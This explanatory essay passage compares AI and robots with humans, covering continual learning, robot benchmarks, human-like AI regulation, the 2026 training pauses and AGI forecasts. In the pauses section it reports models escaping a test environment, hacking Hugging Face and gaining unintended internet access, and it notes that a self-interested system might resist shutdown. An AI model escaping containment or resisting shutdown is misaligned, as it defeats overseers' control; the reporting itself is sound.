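Continual learning was still an open problem in 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April Hassabis listed it with memory and reasoning as problems researchers had yet to solve. Todd listed learning from more than about a week of experience as a skill at which AI systems were worse than almost all humans. Systems can now finish much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago, but an agent that completes a long task using good notes hasn't necessarily become better at the next one.

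### Whether better systems are more human-like

The performance gap between AI systems and people has narrowed fastest in short text conversations, mathematics and puzzles with a clear goal. It has narrowed much less in lasting memory and learning from little data. Better performance has not reliably made systems more like people, and has sometimes made them less so.

Reading shows this well. People slow down at words they don't expect, and psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

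surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word | the words before it).

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers can calculate surprisal from a language model's probabilities and check whether it predicts the time people spend reading each word. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared models of different sizes. The larger models were better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting how long people took to read it. One reason was that the larger models had been trained on so much text that they could predict names at which an ordinary reader hesitates.

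GPT-4.5 had the same trouble in the Turing test, where it needed a persona prompt to stop sounding as if it had read everything. That prompt and Centaur's training show that developers can make a model behave more like a person when they try to, but Centaur's recall of 256 digits suggests that the underlying mechanism can remain very different.

Continual learning may be an exception, because a machine needs it both to perform as well as people and to function like them. An assistant that can't learn as it works will do some jobs worse than a person, so companies have a reason to solve the problem. If they succeed, their systems will share an important feature of human development, even if those systems learn by a method no brain uses.

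## How robots compare with people in physical work

A machine that functions just like a human being would need a body, because it would have to cook, carry and mend things. An AI system in a data centre could pass every test of conversation, reasoning and memory and still be unable to wash a cup. Some definitions of AGI cover only non-physical work, so a system could meet one of them without being able to do most of what a plumber or a nurse does in a day.

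### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing a cup and picking it up feels easy because large, highly evolved parts of the brain handle it without our noticing.

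The same gap can appear within a single AI model. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but Moravec would have expected the contrast between the written and robot results.

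Walking is a weaker example of the paradox than it used to be. In April 2026 a full-size humanoid finished an obstacle course in Beijing without remote control, according to a press release from its maker, X-Humanoid (2026). The company acknowledged in the same release that most of the other robots needed remote assistance, preset routes or help on the spot. The harder problems now are using hands and coping with unfamiliar places.

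### From camera images to motor commands

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and a task and outputs motor commands. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated robot with wheels, a bending torso and two arms. A large network, already trained on images and text, processes the pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, along with the positions of the joints. A smaller network then produces the next 30 commands. Each command has 21 numbers: three for the wheels, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

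The smaller network learns by *flow matching*. Training takes a movement *a* that somebody recorded and blends it with random noise *ε*, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*x* = *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*

The network takes *x*, *t* and the camera images as input and learns to predict *ε* − *a*, the direction from the movement to the noise. To produce a movement, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. If the recorded command for one joint is 0.2, the noise is 1.0 and *t* is ½, then *x* is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.6 gives the recorded command, 0.2. The noise is useful because there are many good ways to reach for a cup, and a network that learned their average might steer the hand between two of them and knock the cup over.

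A humanoid also has to stay upright. The Californian company Figure AI uses three networks, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). The first interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. The second turns the first network's output into joint commands 200 times a second. The third handles balance and walking, and Figure says this network replaced more than 109,000 lines of hand-written code.

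Most of the recorded movements come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while it stores the images and commands. Figure trained its first version on about 500 hours of teleoperation, and later trained the balance network on over 1,000 hours of human motion. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used one of the largest collections, with over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, about six times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Its model succeeded in 57.4% of attempts on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best.

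### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in a simulated house, with tasks such as turning on a radio, storing food and making pizza. A run counts as a success only if the robot meets every condition of the task. The contest also gives a Q-score, the fraction of conditions met. In 2026 the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. People completed the tasks by operating the same simulated robot, taking just under six minutes on average, so its body is good enough and most failures must come from whatever controls it.

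The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its runs in the organisers' hidden test, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their own entry, the runner-up a year later, completed 41.2%.

| System | Who ran the test | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, 50 tasks | Organisers, hidden versions | 12.4% |
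| 2026 runner-up, 100 tasks | Organisers, hidden versions | 41.2% |
| A²-MEAS, 100 tasks | Organisers, hidden versions | 32% |
| A²-MEAS with a larger language model, 100 tasks | Its developers, public versions | 45.4% |
| An agent using GPT-6 Astra, 100 tasks | Its developers, one run per task | 37% |

The average covers large differences between tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes A²-MEAS, lists its results for each task on the public versions. A²-MEAS installed a modem and cooked hot dogs in all ten runs, cooked bacon in two and never made a pizza. When storing food, it met 84% of the conditions on average but finished the job only once.

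Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task if it can't recover from mistakes. Simulated robots rarely fail at shorter two-armed tasks. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports winning a different contest with a 99.3% success rate, which the organisers measured on 1,000 unpublished versions of each task.

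### A language model in control of the robot

Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the household tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model not built specifically for robots. Astra practised each task on training versions and wrote notes for itself. During the test, it looked at the camera images, measured distances and set one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper. An ordinary program then worked out how to move the joints. Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's trained robot model.

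The comparison favors Astra because the team picked tasks on which its own model was weak. However, the 37% in the table comes from another team's Astra agent and covers all 100 tasks. That score is not far below the runner-up's, which trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Housework is evidently hard partly because it requires planning and noticing mistakes, and a model that is good at thinking can help with those.

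Astra would still be impractical for housework. The simulation paused while Astra was computing, and a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone, and cost tens of dollars. The simulator also measured distances to about a thousandth of a millimetre, while real depth cameras are often wrong by a few millimetres. The result therefore weakens the case for Moravec's paradox in deciding what to do, but is much weaker evidence about skilful movement in a real kitchen.

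### Real robots in familiar and unfamiliar rooms

After training on 200 recorded examples of each of 12 tabletop tasks, the movement model A²-MEAS succeeded in 57.9% of attempts on a physical robot, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. A²-MEAS pushed back a keyboard without hitting anything in 17 of 20 attempts, but unpacked a parcel in only five and fetched and returned medicine in four. *LM-X* (2026) reports 73.5% for its own model on seven other tasks and 36.4% for π0.5. Both sets of results come from developers testing their own models against rivals, and every model had trained on the tasks used in the tests.

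Robots may perform worse when their surroundings change. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a standard test setup that other laboratories can copy cheaply, and includes results for an older, simpler model called ACT. ACT succeeded in nine of 50 attempts under familiar conditions and three of 40 under changed ones. That is too few attempts to show how large the drop is, and newer models do better.

In a well-known test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug. A²-MEAS makes filter coffee in about four minutes, and its developers say it has made over a hundred cups. But it follows a rehearsed routine that leaves out the searching. When the robot had failed to grasp the filter, simply trying again worked in 14 of 100 attempts. Trying again worked in 94 with an added network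 that took account of the failed attempt, a kind of adjustment people make without thinking.

The closest thing to Wozniak's test so far is a demonstration from Stanford and Caltech. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, in a kitchen it had never seen, choosing from ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot collected coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine whose location it had recorded earlier. The videos show that it can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds, and independent success rates from unfamiliar homes are hard to find.

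Some household robots also depend on hidden human help. In October 2025 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, 1X's humanoid robot for the home. An employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operated it throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Since a person was already controlling the robot, better AI alone would not have made it as fast as a human.

### Long shifts in a factory

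On 13 May 2026 Figure broadcast its humanoids sorting packages for eight hours. Each robot had to find a package's barcode and place the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Figure's chief executive said that the robots worked autonomously and that people take about three seconds per package. The robots sorted 230 packages in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds, according to money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад* ("Humanoid Robots Already Work Full Time in a Warehouse"). The company then extended the test, and the total in techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* works out to one every 2.9 seconds.

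By the company's own figures, the robots kept up a human pace for days. But the packages went round in a loop inside Figure's building, and viewers saw the robots drop bags and let a box through the wrong way up. Four robots took turns, so none worked for 64 hours on its own, and one that detected a fault in itself could walk off and call for a replacement. Figure had shown the same task in a video almost a year earlier, so the broadcast is good evidence of stamina but weak evidence of versatility. As late as August, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that people still had the advantage in factory work.

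Figure also reported in November 2025 that its previous model had run for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at a plant owned by BMW, a customer, and had loaded over 90,000 metal parts. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, broke down most often.

### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the billions of dollars being spent on training humanoids won't give them skilful hands. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, he says, but companies train their robots mainly on camera images. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record them, and nobody has done the same for touch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune*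 that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

Brooks supports his case with an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it within seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, which shows how much touch contributes. She still lights the match, so sight and practice can partly make up for missing touch, although she learned the skill with normal touch.

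Figure's package sorting counts somewhat against Brooks's view, since the company says its robots worked from camera images alone. But turning over a parcel takes much less dexterity than doing up a button. A²-MEAS's movement model did worst at tasks where a person relies on feel, such as cutting open a parcel and getting medicine out of a confined space. These tasks are also difficult in other ways, so the lack of touch may not be why it failed. A fair test would train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch sensors. The results from Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings show that more recordings help, but not how much a robot could learn to do without touch.

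Teleoperation may also limit what robots learn. A person who controls a gripper remotely usually feels little of what it touches, so she can't demonstrate skills that need a fingertip's sensitivity. Video of people using their own hands shows those skills, but not how hard the fingers press.

### Hands, energy and wear

A robot's body is also far from matching a human one. The robot's touch and energy numbers below are Figure's own, for its Figure 03 model, and the working hours are those from BMW.

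| | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | More than 20 independent joint movements | One, opening and closing, for each gripper in the BEHAVIOR Challenge |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors in the hairless skin of each hand | Fingertip sensors that detect a weight of three grams |
| Energy | About 2.9 kWh of food a day | 2.3 kWh battery, which lasts about five hours |
| Working life | About 70,000 hours in a 40-year career | Over 1,250 hours in an 11-month trial |
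| Repair | Outer skin renews itself in about a month; a broken finger heals in about six weeks | Technicians replace the part |

Energy use is the smallest of these gaps. Figure's battery holds about as much energy as 2,000 kilocalories of food. It supplies about 460 watts, roughly twice what a person uses in light manual work. The gap is much wider if the robot also needs a model such as Astra running in a data centre. One charge doesn't last an eight-hour shift, but another robot can take over while the first recharges.

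The working lives in the table aren't directly comparable, because the trial ended before anyone knew how long the robots could have lasted. Industrial robot arms run for tens of thousands of hours with maintenance, but a humanoid has more joints in less space, and its hands take most of the impacts. Human hands can heal from impacts while still in use, which robots in service can't do. Even Figure's self-diagnosing robots only report faults, and people make the repairs. A machine can still match human work without healing itself, as long as somebody maintains it.

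Brooks doubts that robot hardware will improve nearly as fast as computing. Chips became cheaper because engineers could keep shrinking their parts, but a machine that has to lift a box can't shrink very far. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines may be four times larger than they need to be, so shrinking them might eventually cut their price to a quarter. Size also makes walking robots dangerous. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and hits much harder if it falls on somebody. Brooks expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

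## Who is trying to build such machines, and what could stop them

The last of the six conditions is that somebody wants to build a machine just like a human being and is free to do it. Many people want a machine that can do human work, but fewer want one that resembles a person, and most of those who do care only about how it talks or looks. Researchers who want to reproduce what happens inside a brain have the least funding.

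### Three groups with different aims

The large AI companies want systems that perform as well as people or better. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI by the paid work a system can do, which doesn't require the system to resemble a person. Some companies reject the resemblance. In IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, says that AI should augment human intelligence and is therefore "not like a human being".

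This group has most of the money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of that pays for ordinary cloud computing, so the four are spending less than that on human-level AI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

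Makers of artificial companions and some makers of humanoid robots want their products to resemble people. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on the text messages of a friend who had died, and her company went on to release Replika, an app that gives each user an artificial friend. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built a mechanical double of himself in 2006 to study how people react to a human presence. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng cut open the leg of its humanoid on stage because viewers suspected a person was inside. Most humanoid companies, though, copy the human shape because stairs, doors and tools suit it. Figure, whose robots sort packages, announced over $1 billion of new funding in 2025. None of these products needs to work the way a brain does or grow up as a child does.

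Brain emulation researchers are trying to reproduce the brain's mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 of them in the world. More than twice as many AI company employees signed one public statement in July 2026. At recent prices, just mapping one human brain would cost twelve times what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Enthusiasm alone would not overcome that cost, but the field is also small because few people with money want what these researchers are trying to make.

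### Why customers may not want human traits

Suppose an insurance company wants a machine to handle claims. A machine just like a human being would tire in the afternoon and forget the details of last month's cases. It would also have its own interests, so it might ask for a raise or leave for a better job. The insurer would pay extra for a machine without these traits. Developers also see self-interest as a safety risk, because a system that wants to keep running has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

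A complete copy of a person would be an even worse product. It might have experiences, and owning it might then amount to slavery. It would also need thousands of graphics processors to run, so a company that wants what only a human being can provide can hire one for much less.

Commercial success could therefore lead developers away from human likeness, as it did with chess programs that play better than anyone alive. But people do pay for human weaknesses when they want a machine that resembles a person. Maia, a chess program that researchers released in 2020, predicts the moves that amateurs of a given strength would make, including their blunders, which makes it a more natural opponent for a learner. Companions are a larger market, though nobody has measured it well. *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of 6,000 regular AI users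 in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, and people who want an artificial partner may well use other products.

Even where there is demand for human-like machines, it is for human-like behaviour. An AI companion has to seem tired at midnight, but its developer can achieve that with a sentence in a prompt, without building a machine that gets tired.

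### Suleyman's case against AI that seems to be a person

Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, and in August 2025 he argued that companies should deliberately avoid this kind of resemblance. His case goes roughly as follows:

1. With existing technology and some that will mature in two or three years, a developer could combine fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, apparent desires, and the freedom to set goals and use tools.
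2. Such a system could say that it has feelings, and its memory would keep its story consistent.
3. People can't help attributing consciousness to something that remembers, talks and acts like this, and nobody could prove them wrong.
4. Some of them would become dependent or deluded, and some would campaign for the system's rights, which would divide society and draw concern away from people and animals.
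5. So companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person".

Suleyman thinks the system would not be conscious, and compares it to a philosophical zombie. He wants an AI always to present itself as an AI and never to claim to feel shame, jealousy or suffering. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

He concedes that memory, planning and autonomy make an AI much more useful, so companies will keep adding them. He would mainly have them leave out talk about feelings. If everyone took his advice, AI systems might work more like people while sounding less like them. If functionalists are right about experience, leaving out the talk would not prevent the experience and would only remove one weak piece of evidence for it.

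Suleyman's claim that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if somebody engineers it is doubtful. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him, which Microsoft surely had not planned. Models learn from human writing, so they may talk like people with feelings unless developers train them not to. Suleyman also expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to build such a system. If so, restraint by the large companies would make these systems less common but would not prevent them.

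### Copying people for the sake of their values

Some people who fear advanced AI want brain emulations as a possibly safer route to a very capable machine. Nobody knows how to give an AI system good values reliably, but an accurate copy of a decent person would start out with that person's values. A machine that only matched human performance would not serve this purpose.

Others who share the fear think research towards emulation is harmful. They argue that researchers will learn how to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. If a part is powerful, say because it explains how people learn from so few examples, AI companies will use it without waiting for the rest. The world would then have more capable AI but no trustworthy copies of people. Using machine learning to fill gaps in brain measurements makes this worse. It is easier to find something that works than to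 find what a human brain does, so the copy would become more capable but less human.

The objection is right about the order in which results would come, but the size of the harm depends on how much AI companies would gain from neuroscience. So far they have needed little of it, since today's networks descend from a simplified model of a neuron from 1943. One rough estimate is that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The harm would be larger if the research became well funded and began to succeed. A more practical problem for supporters is that emulation is so far behind AI that it may arrive after AI reaches the human level, too late for their purpose. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might also drift away from the original's character.

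### Rules on human-like services

China has the most detailed rules on AI that resembles humans. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article.

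Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them after every two hours of continuous use. The service may not prolong a conversation to keep a user who wants to leave. Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact, and may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member. They must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

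The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), too small to matter much to a big company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment. In July the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect, so the rules evidently affected what companies offered.

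The rules still allow adults to have artificial partners, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the industry's healthy development among the official aims. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction"), describe draft rules on digital humans and a set of standards for humanoid robots, which may extend the approach to faces and bodies. Other places have also introduced rules. California, for example, has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might think otherwise.

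These rules affect human likeness but hardly affect human-level AI. The Chinese rules expressly exclude work assistants and scientific research. All these rules mainly affect the target of indistinguishable behaviour, because a company can't openly sell a machine that passes for a person if it has to keep telling customers that it isn't one. A laboratory could still build such a machine, and labelling it would not change how it works.

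### The training pauses of 2026

Restraints on human-level AI have so far come from the companies themselves. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model.

| Company | What it stopped | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs |
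| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | To improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended) | At least six weeks, until January |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the first pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended the second pause on 1 October, after teams of its agents had searched for ways to break out and the company had fixed the flaws they found. The models now train without internet access. In August OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

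Anthropic's postponement is longer, and the company may extend it if its security isn't good enough by January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic Delays Pre-Training of Its Next AI Model by More Than Six Weeks"), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model in research to make the next one more capable.

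Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. But the company had already told investors about the delay in October, and because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, the author believes that some delay did occur. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so the delay did not stop its sales. These pauses add up to weeks so far, which makes little difference to whether people ever build a human-level machine.

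### Calls for a slower pace

A longer delay would require rivals to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Within hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

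On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to make companies assess risks before training a model, submit to outside audits and admit independent evaluators. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend the wait or block training. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Those limits would not restrict a machine that only matched human intelligence.

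David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. His worry about who would pay is fair, but it doesn't address the argument about risk. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that by the beginning of December there was a voluntary accord from September but no new laws or real enforcement.

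Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Of these proposals, his is the most likely to delay human-level AI for long, but it depends on China's agreement. None of the proposals would limit how closely a machine may resemble a person, so a company could obey all of Amodei's rules and still give its model a human face and made-up childhood memories.

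## Forecasts calculated from trends and assumptions

Some forecasters try to calculate when human-level machines will arrive by extending a trend until it reaches a threshold, or by multiplying the probabilities of everything that has to happen first. Their forecasts for AI systems estimate only when machines will match human performance, and most cover only work done on a computer. Forecasts for whole brain emulation estimate when a machine will work by the same mechanism as a human brain. None of these methods gives a date for a machine with a human body and childhood, or for one with subjective experience.

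### Biological anchors

For several years the best-known calculation was the one Ajeya Cotra made in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. She was forecasting "transformative AI". Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating all the human work that scientific progress needs. Such an AI doesn't have to resemble a person. The brain serves only as a guide to how large a model has to be. The method works like this:

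1. Start from an estimate of the brain's computing, such as Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and multiply it by ten in case engineers' designs are less efficient than the brain's.
2. Work out how much computing it would take to train a model of that size on the hardest tasks people do.
3. Project how much computing a developer could afford each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.
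4. Expect transformative AI at about the time when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The second step uses roughly this formula:

training operations = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the model's operations per second, *H* is the number of seconds one attempt at the task takes, and *N* is the number of attempts the model needs. Suppose *F* is 10¹⁶ and *N* is 10¹⁴. If an attempt takes one second, training takes 10³⁰ operations, but if it takes an hour, training takes 3,600 times as many. Reviewers found this dependence on *H* the most contentious part of the method, because a long task may consist of short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without practising on whole essays.

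Cotra therefore averaged over several values of *H*. She also included quite different anchors, such as all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she gave a 10% probability to every anchor being much too low. She estimated a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. When she released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were still uncertain.

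One input turned out to be badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with what happened, using a report card by John Crox. What matters is effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. If growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(operations needed ÷ operations available) / log(growth per year).

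GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If training AGI takes 10³⁵, training runs would reach that size in 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's model is more complicated, partly because budgets can't keep growing at the same rate forever.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Her main source had measured how quickly programmers found ways to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with less computation. By then that was an easy task with little room for improvement, and progress on harder tasks was much faster. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

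In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which lets AI speed up its own development, gave 2043, and when Crox put in the measured growth rates, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches what people in the field now expect, but the match doesn't confirm the model, since both could be wrong. The corrected version also still assumes that computing power is the main obstacle. Karnofsky points out that developers must also find a way to give an AI system an enormous number of attempts at something like original research, which may be prohibitively difficult.

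Cotra was right that more computing would drive progress, which many of her critics got wrong. But her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn had criticised it for treating inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values, which made the result look more certain than it was.

### Multiplying the conditions

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far more sceptical conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy competition. They forecast the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human worker costs. This is a demanding version of the performance target. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming that those above it on the list had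 happened.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for one worker's output | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% |
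| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

No single guess accounts for the answer. If the 16% were 80%, the product would still be only 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to the six conditions for a machine just like a human being. If each has a 90% chance, and the chances are independent, all six come true with a probability of

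0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

If each has a 70% chance, the probability is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

Someone who thinks each condition will probably be met should still doubt that all of them will be. This is a useful check on optimism, because people tend to forget how many separate things must happen for a plausible story to come true.

The trouble is that the conditions aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is favourable to such machines, so that each condition has a 95% chance, or unfavourable, so that each has a 45% chance. The average for each condition is still 70%, but the probability of all six is now

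½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

That is three times the earlier answer. In practice, a cheap and capable AI would attract investment in chips, help design robots, and make governments more eager to have it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. This is the correct method, but it is hard to carry out because the later estimates concern a world very unlike the present one. For their estimate about chips and electricity, they have to imagine that AI can already do almost any job for less than $25 an hour. Companies would then have an enormous incentive to build power stations and chip factories, but they would have to build them before the deadline, so 46% does not look low to me.

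 Power stations and chip factories take years to build.

Multiplying probabilities this way also leaves out alternative routes. One of the six conditions is that people either measure brains in enough detail or find a learning process that makes the measurements unnecessary. If each route has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. A forecaster who counts only the route she can imagine in detail will get too low a number. In the table, for instance, an AI that learned no faster than people could still do their work if developers trained it once and copied it a million times.

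Most of those ten probabilities are low because of the deadline. If a war delayed the work until 2050, that would count as a failure. The estimate of 0.4% is therefore very weak evidence about whether people will ever build such a machine.

### Extending the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form,

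P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the system succeeds half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to reach it is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, this takes about 15 months, until May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019, it takes about 27 months, until May 2028. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

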